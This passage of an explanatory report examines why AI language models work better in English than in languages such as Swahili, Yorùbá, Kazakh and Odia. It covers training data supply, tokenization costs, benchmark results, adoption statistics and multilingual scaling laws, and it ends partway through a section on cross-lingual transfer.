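# Market incentives behind uneven AI model quality across languages and dialects

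## How AI models come to work well in some languages and not in others

A large language model is a program that answers questions, translates and writes by predicting text, one short piece at a time. It learns to do this from a training corpus, which is a collection of text or speech. The best-known systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, accept questions in dozens of languages but usually work best for English speakers. They tend to work less well for speakers of Swahili, Amharic or Wolof, and for many English speakers whose variety of English differs from the one schools and publishers use.

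"Poorer" can mean any of the following:

- the model is less accurate, so that its answers contain more errors or read less naturally;
- the same task costs more money, even where the answer is just as good;
- the developer does not offer the language at all.

The last case is easy to confuse with the first, because a model will often produce some text in a language that its developer never committed to supporting. *KiranaBench* (2026), a test in which models run a simulated neighbourhood shop, includes Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. One of the models tested is LFM2.5, whose developers list ten supported languages, none of them Indian. A low Hindi score for that model would reflect a lack of intended support more than a defect in the product.

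How well an AI model works in a language depends partly on things developers don't control, such as how much text its speakers have written, and partly on developers' decisions about which data to buy, filter and weight, and what to test and fix. Swahili is a useful example to follow through this process. About 5 million people speak it as a first language and some 90 million more as a second, across Tanzania, Kenya and neighbouring countries.

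### Languages, dialects and resources

A dialect is a variety of a language tied to a region or social group, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. The standard variety is the one that schools, government and publishing favour. Standard Swahili dates from the 1930s, when a committee under British colonial rule based it on the Zanzibar dialect. Congo Swahili, with about 11 million speakers, differs from it considerably, and speakers of other Swahili dialects cannot understand the Katanga form at all. Newspapers and ministries write in Standard Swahili, so a corpus of published Swahili will contain mostly that variety. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) suspect that developers also favour prestigious varieties, such as Mandarin or Modern Standard Arabic, because they expect these to be more widely useful.

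A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech to train models on, however many people speak it. Researchers often use the term more loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of how papers define the term, found definitions based on money and history, human and digital resources, existing data and linguistic knowledge, and how much say speakers have over the technology. *ABAQUS* (2026) describes a body of work in which a language counts as low-resource when linguists have documented little of its structure. The narrow definition is better for asking why the gaps exist, because defining "low-resource" as "poor" or "politically neglected" would assume an answer to whether data or money is to blame.

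### Collecting and filtering text

Most developers start with text from the web, and many use Common Crawl, a foundation that copies web pages on a very large scale and gives the copies away. It can only copy the Swahili that people have already put online, and nobody knows exactly how much there is. Estimates differ widely even for English. Daniel Gerszon Mahler, in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), puts English at nearly half of all web addresses, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts it at about a fifth of web pages, barely ahead of Chinese.

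The crawler, the program that fetches the pages, starts from a list of addresses, and decisions about that list affect which pages it collects. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, reports on its blog that the foundation has been gathering addresses of pages in languages other than English since October 2024. By the time of his post, 67 people had supplied more than 4,700 addresses.

Next, a detector labels each page with a language. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) explain in *FineWeb2* that the choice of detector determines which languages the corpus can include, because pages in a language the detector has no label for are either lost or labeled as another language. One common detector has 107 labels, and another has 176. For FineWeb2, a public corpus, the team chose one with 1,880, accepting slightly worse results for some lower-resource languages in exchange for wider coverage.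 Other teams keep only English. In *about language distribution*, a thread on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, a user called Leon-Leee asked the makers of one dataset about its mix of languages. They replied that the web portion contained only English documents and that they had discarded the rest without processing them.

Rarity makes a detector's mistakes more damaging. Let *x* be the share of all pages that are in the language, *r* the share of those that the detector finds, and *f* the share of all other pages to which it wrongly gives the label. The proportion of labelled pages that really are in the language is then

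*xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*).

Suppose that one page in 10,000 is in Swahili, and that a language detector finds 95% of these but also wrongly labels 0.1% of all other pages as Swahili. Fewer than one in ten of the pages labelled Swahili would then be Swahili. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real and takes work to fix. Penedo and colleagues trained a series of small models on Swahili pages, each time removing more of the pages the detector was unsure about. They got the best results after removing almost 65% of the pages.

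Other rules discard low-quality pages, using measures such as average word length or the share of lines that end in punctuation. Developers worked out many of these rules on English text. German words are longer and Chinese words shorter, so a limit that suits English can discard good text in other languages. Penedo and colleagues adjusted the limits for each language automatically, and trained 207 models on nine test languages to find the best way to do it. Their finished corpus holds about 570 million words of Swahili, 262 billion of German and 1.7 billion of Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million speakers.

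Figures like these depend on how much effort went into collecting text, as well as on how much text exists. CC-100, an older general-purpose corpus, holds about 54 million words of Pashto, and FineWeb2 has 337 million of Southern Pashto. *PashtoCorp* (2026), from a project devoted to Pashto alone, has 1.25 billion. The projects filter and count in different ways, so the ratios are rough. Printed books, newspaper archives and radio recordings could add more, but only if someone pays for the licences, scanning or transcription.

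### Splitting text into tokens

A model reads text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. Before training, the developer fixes a vocabulary of tokens, usually between 100,000 and 260,000 in recent models. In the most common method, a program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs together in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Frequent English words end up as single tokens, while words from a language that is scarce in the sample stay split into several tokens.

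Developers may have to take the scarcity as given, but they decide what goes into the sample and how large the vocabulary is. Meta increased its vocabulary from 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 to about 200,000 in Llama 4, according to Somide (2026) in *The African Language Tax*. Customers have to accept these choices, because changing the vocabulary means changing the model. Someone who has the model itself has more options, such as the method for adding tokens after training that Churchill and Skiena (2026) propose in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*.

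The usual yardstick is the token premium, the extra tokens needed to say the same thing in another language, relative to English. *Inherited Weights* (2026) expresses it as a ratio:

premium = tokens for a text in the language / tokens for the same text in English.

A premium of 2 means twice the tokens and, where the provider charges per token, twice the price. It also halves the content that fits into the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The premium can be falsely low when a vocabulary lacks a script altogether, because the software may replace a long passage with a single "unknown" token.

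Using the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-5, Somide counts 1.87 tokens per word for Swahili and 1.22 for English. Somide also calls the ratio, about 1.5, a premium, but it compares tokens per word rather than tokens for the same content. The two measures can differ because the same content can take a different number of words in each language. For example, "I love you" is one word in Swahili, *nakupenda*.

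### Training and human judgements

In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in the corpus, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. Penedo and colleagues note that recent training runs typically use trillions of tokens. At Somide's rate, the Swahili in FineWeb2 is about 1.1 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of a one-trillion-token run.

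Developers choose how often text in each language appears in training, and can show the model the same Swahili pages several times. The model learns less from each repetition, though, and within a fixed amount of training, every additional Swahili token replaces a token of something else, perhaps English or computer code. Developers also rely on cross-lingual transfer, the improvement in one language that comes from training on others. A model that has learned chemistry from English text may be able to answer a chemistry question in Swahili.

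After pre-training, people write model answers for the system to imitate, or compare two of its answers and mark the better one, and further training steers the model towards what they prefer. Very little of this material is available on the web, so developers must mostly commission it for each language or attract volunteers. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes a mix of 80% English and 20% all other languages combined at this stage. A public collection of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, contains 126 languages, but according to *mR3* (2025) 52% of it is English and the next largest share, 10%, is Polish. That ranking reflects who visits the site. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) sought broader coverage in *MENLO*, a project at Meta, and gathered 6,423 judged pairs of answers in 47 language varieties,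 an average of fewer than 140 for each.

### Testing, release and price

Developers find a model's faults in a language by testing it in that language. Many languages have few tests, and Penedo and colleagues found that many of those available were machine translations, some with English words left in the questions. Firms can get good tests by paying for them. Apple collected hundreds of prompts from native speakers in each language it supports, after its raters had found translated prompts unnatural. The firm then decides whether a bad score in a language such as Swahili delays a release.

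Developers also choose which languages to offer. Apple adds languages in phases to avoid harming quality in the ones it already supports. Other choices are harder to justify. Occhini and colleagues note that Microsoft released a translation system for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in May 2013, when Somali, Cantonese and Igbo, with tens of millions of speakers, had none. Klingon had neither abundant text nor a large market, and they attribute the choice to developers' personal preferences.

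How a model is released determines who can improve it afterwards. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a university in Nairobi could train one further on Swahili text and run it on its own machines. A closed model is available only through its owner's service, and outsiders can alter it only as far as the owner allows.

Providers generally charge developers who build on their models by the token, at the same rate for every language. This seemingly neutral rate passes the token premium on to the customer. Per-token prices are also hard to compare across providers, because tokenizers differ in how finely they split text. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) found that the same English text came to 84,000 tokens with the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude 5 models and to between 52,000 and 54,000 with the other tokenizers in the comparison. Prices therefore need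 to be compared per document rather than per token.

An AI firm has both fixed and running costs for each language it serves. Fixed costs, such as cleaning a Swahili corpus, hiring Swahili-speaking raters and writing Swahili tests, do not depend on the number of users, so revenue from a small or poor market may never cover them. Running costs come from the computing needed for each answer, and grow with use and the number of tokens. A firm can therefore lose money on a language even if it earns more from each answer than it spends on computing.

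### Three explanations

The main explanations for the gaps, in brief, are these:

- **Missing data.** Models do worse in some languages because people have produced too little digital text and speech in them for a model to learn from.
- **Segment choice.** Firms decide, or simply fall into the habit of deciding, to invest in some groups of customers and not in others, and they favour those who can pay.
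- **A passing lag.** New technology reaches the largest markets first, and competition and better models will bring the other languages up in time.

Mahler takes the first view in a World Bank article. The explanations can all be partly true, though, and Occhini and colleagues blame both industrial priorities and the supply of web text.

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) observe in *Language Equality has a Price* that richer economies produce more web text, which makes missing data and segment choice hard to tell apart. Where incomes are high, more people are online, more publishers survive, and more shops and public offices keep websites. Higher incomes also pay for subscriptions and attract advertisers. If model quality rises with the amount of text, it will therefore tend to rise with spending power too, and the correlation alone cannot establish which matters.

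Past business decisions also affect how much text exists today. People write more in a language once they have a keyboard, a spellchecker and a search engine that work in it, and firms built many of those tools first for customers who could pay. Some of the text that developers now lack is missing for that reason. Languages where text and wealth do not go together are more informative. Icelandic speakers are rich and few, and have written a modest amount. Swahili has perhaps two hundred times as many speakers as Icelandic, most of them in poor countries, and a third as much text in FineWeb2.

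## How large the gaps between languages are, and what they cost users

Researchers disagree about why the gaps exist but mostly accept the same measurements. They usually ask a model the same questions in English and in another language, then compare the scores. The best models lose only a few points in Hindi, while weaker ones lose most of their accuracy in Yorùbá. Averages across models can therefore mislead, as a recent test in two Central Asian languages illustrates.

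### Kazakh and Mongolian

About 19 million people speak Kazakh and about 6 million speak Mongolian. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models on 50 questions with parallel English, Kazakh and Mongolian versions. The questions covered general facts, reasoning, technical subjects, and Kazakh and Mongolian culture. Each model answered every question under five conditions, for 2,000 responses in total. In two of the conditions, the model translated the question into English, answered it in English and translated the answer back. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did much of the marking from an answer sheet, giving up to two points each for accuracy, fluency and completeness.

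When the models answered directly, they averaged 90.7% in English, 13.8 percentage points higher than in Kazakh (76.9%) and 16.7 points higher than in Mongolian (74.0%). Without one model, Cohere's Aya Expanse, the gaps shrink to about 6 and 8 points. Aya Expanse scored 82.3% in English, 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian, and it often wrote Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh. Beibitkhan describes it as a model for more than 100 languages, but Cohere lists only 23 for this version, and neither Kazakh nor Mongolian is among them.

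Five models trained mainly on English, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, lost 4 points in Kazakh and 5 in Mongolian, or two to three more wrong answers on a 50-question test. Two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, lost 12 and 16 points. Translating through English recovered 2 to 4 points for the Chinese models and none for those trained mainly on English.

Average fluency in Kazakh fell by 11 points. One model in eight writing in the wrong language could cause nearly all of that drop, so the other models' Kazakh probably read well even where the content was wrong, which would give users little warning of a mistake.

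### African languages

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares world regions on three tasks: identifying a language, sorting texts by topic, and answering questions about a passage. All three models compared, which date from 2024 and 2025, scored lowest in African languages. The best of them averaged 77.5% in African languages, 87.0% in South Asian languages and 93.1% in those of western, northern and southern Europe. The gap also depends on the task. In 14 African languages, GPT-4.1 was about 3 points worse than in English at recognising what a customer wants, but more than 22 points worse at maths.

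Newer models still have a gap between languages. On *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking test in English and ten African languages, GPT-5.2 scored 97.5 in English and averaged 81.9 in the African languages when it had evidence to read. Its lowest score, 71.2, was in Swahili, which has more web text than most of the other nine.

Smaller open-weight models do much worse. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested several models of up to 32 billion parameters in 16 African languages, mainly on multiple-choice exam questions professionally translated from English. The models were about half as accurate in these languages as in English, and the gap widened with model size. Between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, compared with 25% for random guessing.

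Low accuracy would matter less if a model could flag its doubtful answers, because a clinic or bank could then send those questions to its staff. Grimbly calculated that seven of these models could answer only 7.6% of questions in African languages (95% interval, 5.1% to 10.4%) if their error rate had to match their error rate in English. Even with a perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones, they could answer only about half.

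Part of the problem has to do with what a question is about. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, separated this from the language of the question. Native speakers wrote 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, mostly on population and health statistics such as the fertility rate, and then translated them into English. The team asked every question about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, and put all 1,500 combinations to eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The average scores in English and Yorùbá were roughly these:

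| Country in the question | Asked in English | Asked in Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| United States or Britain | 50% | 27% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 11% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language. In English, the models score 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on the other questions, and asking the Nigerian questions in Yorùbá lowers the score by only 9 more. But the models lose almost half of their correct answers in Yorùbá on both sets of questions. The 9-point drop looks small mainly because they answered so few of the Nigerian questions correctly in English.

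Again, the averages don't show how widely the models differed. On the Nigerian questions, GPT-5.6 scored 28% in English, 22% in Yorùbá and 31% in Igbo, while Mistral Large 3 scored 17% in English and 2% in Yorùbá. Two smaller models adapted to Nigerian or other African languages did no better than the large ones, getting at most 15% right in any language.

Afolabi and colleagues also let the models answer in English while keeping the questions in the Nigerian languages. Average scores changed by less than 2 points, so the team infers that the models do not know the facts. The experiment rules out trouble writing the languages as the explanation, but the models still had to read questions in languages such as Yorùbá and may have misunderstood them.

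A Nigerian can avoid the loss from language by switching to English, but the model will still be missing facts. How often missing facts matter depends on what the user asks. Most of the Nigerian answers (81) come from a single survey report, and few people ask a chatbot for such figures. In a follow-up in English on all 54 African countries, the team's best model got 26% of statistical questions right, but 96% of questions on culture and 98% on politics. *Afri-MCQA*, an earlier test of everyday culture in 15 African languages, found that understanding the language was a larger problem than missing facts.

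### Indian languages

India's larger languages do better. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn a question in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil or Telugu into a working database query. In a sample of 500 tasks, the average score for the five languages was below the English score by 6.1 points for GPT-5.4 Mini, 6.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 18.6 for Gemma 3 27B. For Sarvam 105B, which an Indian company trained for Indian languages, the gap was 7.0 points.

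The gap also varies by skill. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) compares ten models on MILU 1.5, a test available in English and several Indian languages. All ten score higher in English, though the gap is much smaller for the strongest models. The strongest models' scores on maths problems vary by no more than about 3 points across 12 Indian languages, but the leading models' scores on following exact instructions differ by 8.5 to 11.6 points between their best and worst languages. In *IndicIFEval* (2026), an instruction-following test in 14 Indian languages, scores in Hindi come close to those in English.

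*IndicEval* (2026) reports a much larger average gap of 34.8 points on real Indian exam questions in two languages. That average covers only "lower-performing contexts", so it does not represent what a typical user would find.

### What translated questions can show

Most of these tests use questions translated from English, so a difference in scores can't come from one language having harder subjects than another. It can come from the translation, because a mistranslated word or an unnatural phrase lowers the score just as a failure of the model would. The Ewe, Lingala and Wolof versions of Grimbly's main test were translated by way of French, so errors could enter at either step. The original questions may also have been in a model's training data, which would raise its English score more than the others.

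Machine translation may also skew test results. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate questions into 19 Indian languages, then tested six models, including GPT-5.4 Mini. The questions may be easier for that model than for the other five because they use its own phrasing.

Even a perfectly translated test keeps the questions an English speaker chose. A model could score well on an American exam translated into Hausa and still know little about Kano, a mainly Hausa-speaking city in Nigeria.

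Researchers can avoid some of these problems by having native speakers take the same test. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, adapted a short comprehension test from English into 11 other languages and gave it to people and to GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3. People scored between 94% and 98% in every language. GPT-4o scored 94% in Spanish, 92% in Catalan, 82% in English and 59% in Japanese. None of the three models did best in English. The human scores make it unlikely that the Japanese questions were harder or badly translated. These are older models, but their results are a reason not to assume that models always do best in English.

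Other tests don't use translation. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) used pairs of sentences in 101 languages, one correct and the other with a single wrong word ending. A model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Open-weight models that had only been pre-trained averaged 98% in the seven languages with the most web text and 65% in the 36 with the least. Those 36 include dead languages such as Gothic, so the average for the languages still spoken may be somewhat higher. The test also covers only grammar, so it doesn't measure whether a model's answers are correct.

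### What the extra tokens cost

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Charging by the character would not have removed the difference. The same year, Ahia and colleagues compared 22 languages and found that speakers of languages with high token counts paid more and tended to get worse results. Solatorio, Vicente and colleagues at the World Bank estimated in *Double Jeopardy and Climate Impact in the Use of Large Language Models* (2024) that about 1.5 billion people spoke languages in which OpenAI's models could cost four to six times as much as in English. In their example, a sentence took 49 tokens in English and 360 in Telugu.

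Those figures are now out of date for many languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports token counts for 2,009 sentences that professional translators had put into Indian languages. Telugu's premium fell from 8.3 with GPT-4's vocabulary to 1.9 with the one OpenAI adopted for GPT-4o and still uses for GPT-5. Hindi's fell from 4.8 to 1.6 and Odia's from 12.5 to 5.0, but the premium for Santali in its own script, Ol Chiki, rose from 12.8 to 13.7.

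As a worked example, take a customer-support chat that needs 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI's list price for GPT-5 was $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The chat therefore costs

800 × $1.25 / 1,000,000 + 400 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.001 + $0.004 = $0.005,

or half a cent. The same chat in Odia needs 4,008 input tokens and 2,004 output tokens, and costs about 2.5 cents. For a business with 100,000 such chats a month, the bills are as follows. The last column gives the amount of content, measured in English tokens, that fits into a context window of 128,000 tokens.

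| Language | Token premium | Monthly bill | Content that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $500 | 128,000 |
| Hindi | 1.57 | $785 | about 82,000 |
| Odia | 5.01 | $2,505 | about 26,000 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 13.72 | $6,860 | about 9,300 |

The calculation uses a chat size assumed by Arimbur and colleagues, and it also assumes that customers get replies in their own language. If the business adds fixed English instructions to each chat, they cost the same whatever the customer's language, which reduces the ratio between the bills. People who use a free chatbot or pay a flat subscription don't get such a bill, but companies that build services on the model do.

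The loss of context can matter as much as the price. An Odia speaker who gives the model a long contract or talks to it for an hour reaches the context limit after about a fifth as much content as an English speaker. Long conversations can also widen the difference in price, because many programs resend the whole history at every turn. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google charges $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. *The Invisible Language Tax* simulates a conversation at these prices in which French takes 1.41 times as many tokens as English. The French version passes 200,000 tokens at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one.

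The premium depends heavily on the model. For Odia it is 1.4 with the vocabulary of Sarvam 105B and 12.9 with that of Mistral-Nemo. Prices per token differ even more. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chats in Odia would cost about 284,000 rupees on GPT-4o and 5,100 on Sarvam 105B, while the same chats in English would cost 57,000 on GPT-4o. An Odia business that finds Sarvam good enough can therefore pay far less than an English-speaking customer of OpenAI, but these estimates don't account for the quality of the answers.

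Outside India the range is similarly wide. Across six current vocabularies, the median language in *The Invisible Language Tax* has a premium of 1.7 to 2.2, while Khmer's ranges from 2.4 to 14.3. Somide counts 7.4 times as many tokens per word for Amharic as for English with GPT-5's vocabulary, but 2.5 times as many with Google's Gemma 4 vocabulary. Amharic generally needs fewer words than English, so both ratios probably overstate the premium.

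### Whether fewer people use AI as a result

If models are worse and more expensive in a language, fewer of its speakers may use them. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tries to measure this effect across 147 economies. It sorts languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, largely by the amount of text in FineWeb2, and labels each country by its dominant language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in low-resource-language countries used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. A year earlier, the figures were 8.5% and 17.2%.

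Much of that gap reflects poverty. When Misra and colleagues adjusted for income per head, electricity, internet access and age, the gap fell from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8), about a fifth of the 10% usage rate in the low-resource-language countries. Three other statistical methods gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points, but the intervals for two of them just include zero. A separate effect of language is therefore likely but not certain, and much smaller than the raw gap.

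The study also found no significant change in the gap from 2024 to 2025. The estimated change was 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. Since the gap is only about 2 points, it could have grown or shrunk considerably without the study detecting it.

The labels are a weak point. The researchers used GPT-5 to pick a single dominant language for each country from its entry in the CIA's *World Factbook*. Nigeria and Kenya count as high-resource, presumably because English is an official language, although most Nigerians grow up speaking Hausa, Yorùbá, Igbo or another Nigerian language. Tanzania, which shares Swahili with Kenya, counts as low-resource. Kazakhstan counts as high-resource, while Indonesia counts as low-resource even though Indonesian is on the researchers' own list of mid-resource languages. Misclassifying countries this way would normally make a real gap look smaller,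 and Misra and colleagues report that other classifications gave similar or larger gaps.

The usage figures are rough too. Misra, Wang and colleagues drew them mainly from Windows computers in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, then scaled them up for phones by assuming that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their other web use. In countries where most people have only a phone, the result depends heavily on that assumption. Only 111 of the 147 economies have their own estimate, and the rest share regional ones. Eight East African countries share a single figure, although the language study puts Sudan and South Sudan in a different group from the other six.

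In the same data, getting online looks like a bigger obstacle to using AI than language does. In the 15 economies with the least internet access, 23% of people who were online used AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. The figure was 34% in Zambia and 33% in Pakistan, both labelled low-resource in the language study. People who are online in those countries are probably better educated and more likely to read English than those who are offline, so language may still keep others from using AI.

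Misra and colleagues write that "the only solution is to build high-quality training datasets for low-resource languages", and that there is no technical workaround. Their study assumes this without testing it. They compared countries' use of AI, but did not measure how well any model worked in the languages concerned or whether more text would have improved it. Use could also be low because developers had enough text and neglected it, or because they advertised and sold their products elsewhere. The study does not adjust for literacy or schooling either, so use could be low because fewer people can read.

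## The case that missing data explains the gaps

A language model learns a language from examples, so the simplest explanation for a weak model is that it had too few. Mahler, writing for the World Bank, says models will be less powerful and less useful if "the data aren't there for the AI models to train on". A spreadsheet works equally well whatever language its menus are in, but Misra and colleagues write that for a language model, language "is the substrate of the technology's functionality". They conclude that without enough text, a model can't perform even reasonably well in a language, and that "there is no workaround".

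Mahler and the Microsoft team both argue that the shortage of text is the bottleneck, and both call for investment in more of it. If they are right, a developer that cared equally about every customer would still have built a model that worked better in English than in Amharic.

### How unevenly text is spread

W3Techs (2026), a firm that surveys websites, found English on 49.7% of the sites whose language it had identified as of 30 June 2026, Spanish on 6.1% and German on 6.0%. Only about 5% of people speak English as a first language. Counts by site may overstate English because a survey may record only one language for a site that has several. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of sites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each.

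Counts of text show much larger differences. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports token counts for six languages in MADLAD-400, a public corpus drawn from Common Crawl. The speaker numbers below are approximate and include second-language speakers.

| Language | Speakers | Tokens in the corpus | Tokens per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 250 million | 705 billion | 2,800 |
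| English | 1.5 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1,900 |
| French | 310 million | 363 billion | 1,200 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1.2 billion | 125 billion | 100 |
| Hindi | 600 million | 7.9 billion | 13 |
| Swahili | 95 million | 770 million | 8 |

Common Crawl's figure for Chinese is probably far too low, since OBDILCI puts Chinese almost level with English on the web. Vaughan acknowledges on the foundation's blog that "our data has always been biased towards English". The figure for Hindi could also be too low, but Common Crawl would have to be missing a very large amount of Hindi text to close a gap of more than a hundredfold.

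Other large languages have even less. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically compiled report that may contain errors, gives each language's share of pages in a 2026 Common Crawl collection. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, accounts for one page in 7,900, and Amharic, with about 35 million, for one in 22,000. Wikipedia is also uneven. According to *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025), it holds 10.7 gigabytes of English text but only 108 megabytes of Hausa, 3.7 of Oromo and 1.1 of Tigrinya. Javanese has 51 megabytes, though it has more native speakers than Italian.

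The number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text because people don't always write the language they speak. Wu Chinese, the language of Shanghai and its region, has about 80 million speakers, but they mostly write Standard Chinese. Speakers of Nigerian Pidgin mostly write English. Faroese has only about 70,000 speakers, but it has schools and newspapers. *FineWeb-2-fao*, the Faroese part of FineWeb2, contains 95 million words, or more than 1,300 per speaker, compared with about six per speaker for Swahili.

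Occhini and colleagues found a related pattern in the number of models that developers have posted on Hugging Face for each language. When languages are ranked by this number, it drops much faster after the 116th, Maithili. Nearly all the languages above that point are official ones, supported by an administration, schools and publishers. Wu and Nigerian Pidgin have ten models each. These model counts could reflect developers' preferences as well as a lack of text.

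### How error falls as text grows

Researchers measure a model's error as its loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next in a text it had not seen. For a model trained on one language, the loss follows a formula known as a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that no model could remove, because nobody can predict every next word. Researchers find the other values by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. Longpre and colleagues carried out 774 training runs on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters.

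For Hindi they estimate β at 0.39. Doubling the text multiplies the last term by 2<sup>−0.39</sup>, or 0.76, so each doubling removes about a quarter of the error that comes from limited text. With their other estimates, that term is about 0.42 for the 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi in the corpus, and would be about 0.04 if Hindi had as much text as English. A larger model would not reduce this part of the error, because model size (*N*) appears only in the middle term.

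The curves for the six languages are nearly parallel, which suggests that extra text helps in much the same way in each. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar et al., 2026) also cites research in which much of the difference between languages disappeared once models had seen equal amounts of text, split equally finely. If no language is inherently much harder for a model, the supply of text becomes a more plausible explanation for the gaps. The estimates for individual languages are rough, though. β ranges from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French, and the Swahili estimate of *E* is zero, which would make Swahili perfectly predictable.

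A developer who runs out of Swahili can train on the same pages again. When a model has read *D* tokens from a corpus that contains only *U* different ones, Longpre and colleagues estimate that the reading is worth

*U* × [1 + (1 − *e*<sup>−λ(*D*/*U* − 1)</sup>) / λ]

tokens of fresh text. The value λ determines how quickly repetition stops helping. However often the developer repeats the corpus, it can never be worth more than *U*(1 + 1/λ). If λ were 0.5, for example, the ceiling would be three times the size of the corpus. In the experiments, the Hindi and Swahili models ran into these diminishing returns.

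### Many languages in one model

Most commercial models serve all their languages with the same parameters. If the model stays the same size, adding languages tends to make it worse in each, an effect that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it by training models on between 4 and 50 languages in equal shares, and extended the scaling law to include the number of languages, *K*:

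*L* = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + *A* *K*<sup>φ</sup> / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* *K*<sup>ψ</sup> / *D*<sup>β</sup>

*L*<sub>∞</sub> is again the error that no model could remove, and *D* is now the number of tokens in each language. They estimate φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04, so quadrupling the number of languages raises the middle term by about 16%, because the languages share the model's limited capacity. It also lowers the last term by about 5%, because training on one language improves the model's performance in others.

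A developer can offset the damage with a bigger model and more training. To multiply the number of languages by *r* without making any of them worse, the cheapest combination is

- parameters × *r*<sup>φ/α</sup>
- total training tokens × *r*<sup>1 + ψ/β</sup>
- computing × *r*<sup>1 + φ/α + ψ/β</sup>, which comes to about *r*<sup>0.97</sup>.

Supporting four times as many languages therefore takes 1.4 times the parameters, 2.74 times the tokens and about 3.8 times the compute. The table applies these ratios to a hypothetical model that grows from 12 languages to 48, with compute calculated by the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token.

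| | 12 languages | 48 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Training tokens, total | 240 billion | 658 billion |
| Training tokens per language | 20 billion | 13.7 billion |
| Computing operations | 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 11.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

If a rented chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the extra computing costs about $17,000. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the same expansion would cost about $280 million more, assuming the ratios hold at that size, which nobody has shown.

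The developer could easily afford the computing for the small model but would not have enough Swahili text. The larger version needs 13.7 billion tokens in every language, and MADLAD-400 has 770 million in Swahili. The developer would have to repeat the Swahili corpus about 18 times, but the calculation assumes that no text is repeated.

Developers rarely give languages equal shares of the training data. One mixture in the *ATLAS* experiments covers 420 languages and gives English 5%, Hindi 1.42%, Swahili 0.72% and Yorùbá 0.06%. In a run of a trillion tokens, even Swahili's small share requires more than nine passes through the available Swahili text. Developers can also build a separate model for one language, or for 10 to 20 languages of a region. Tech Brew's *Studies explore challenges of AI for low-resource languages* (2025) describes a Stanford paper that weighs these options. A single-language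 model doesn't split its parameters among languages, but it benefits less from data in other languages and may not have enough text of its own.

### How much other languages can help

Cross-lingual transfer is the main reason to think there may be a workaround for missing data. Related languages share words and grammar, and languages with the same script can share tokens, so what a model learns from Spanish is partly useful in Catalan.

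Longpre and colleagues measured this by training one model on a single language and another on an equal mixture of that language and a second. They counted the total tokens, *T*, that the mixed model needed to match the loss of the single-language model after 42 billion tokens. The transfer score is

2 − *T* / 42 billion.

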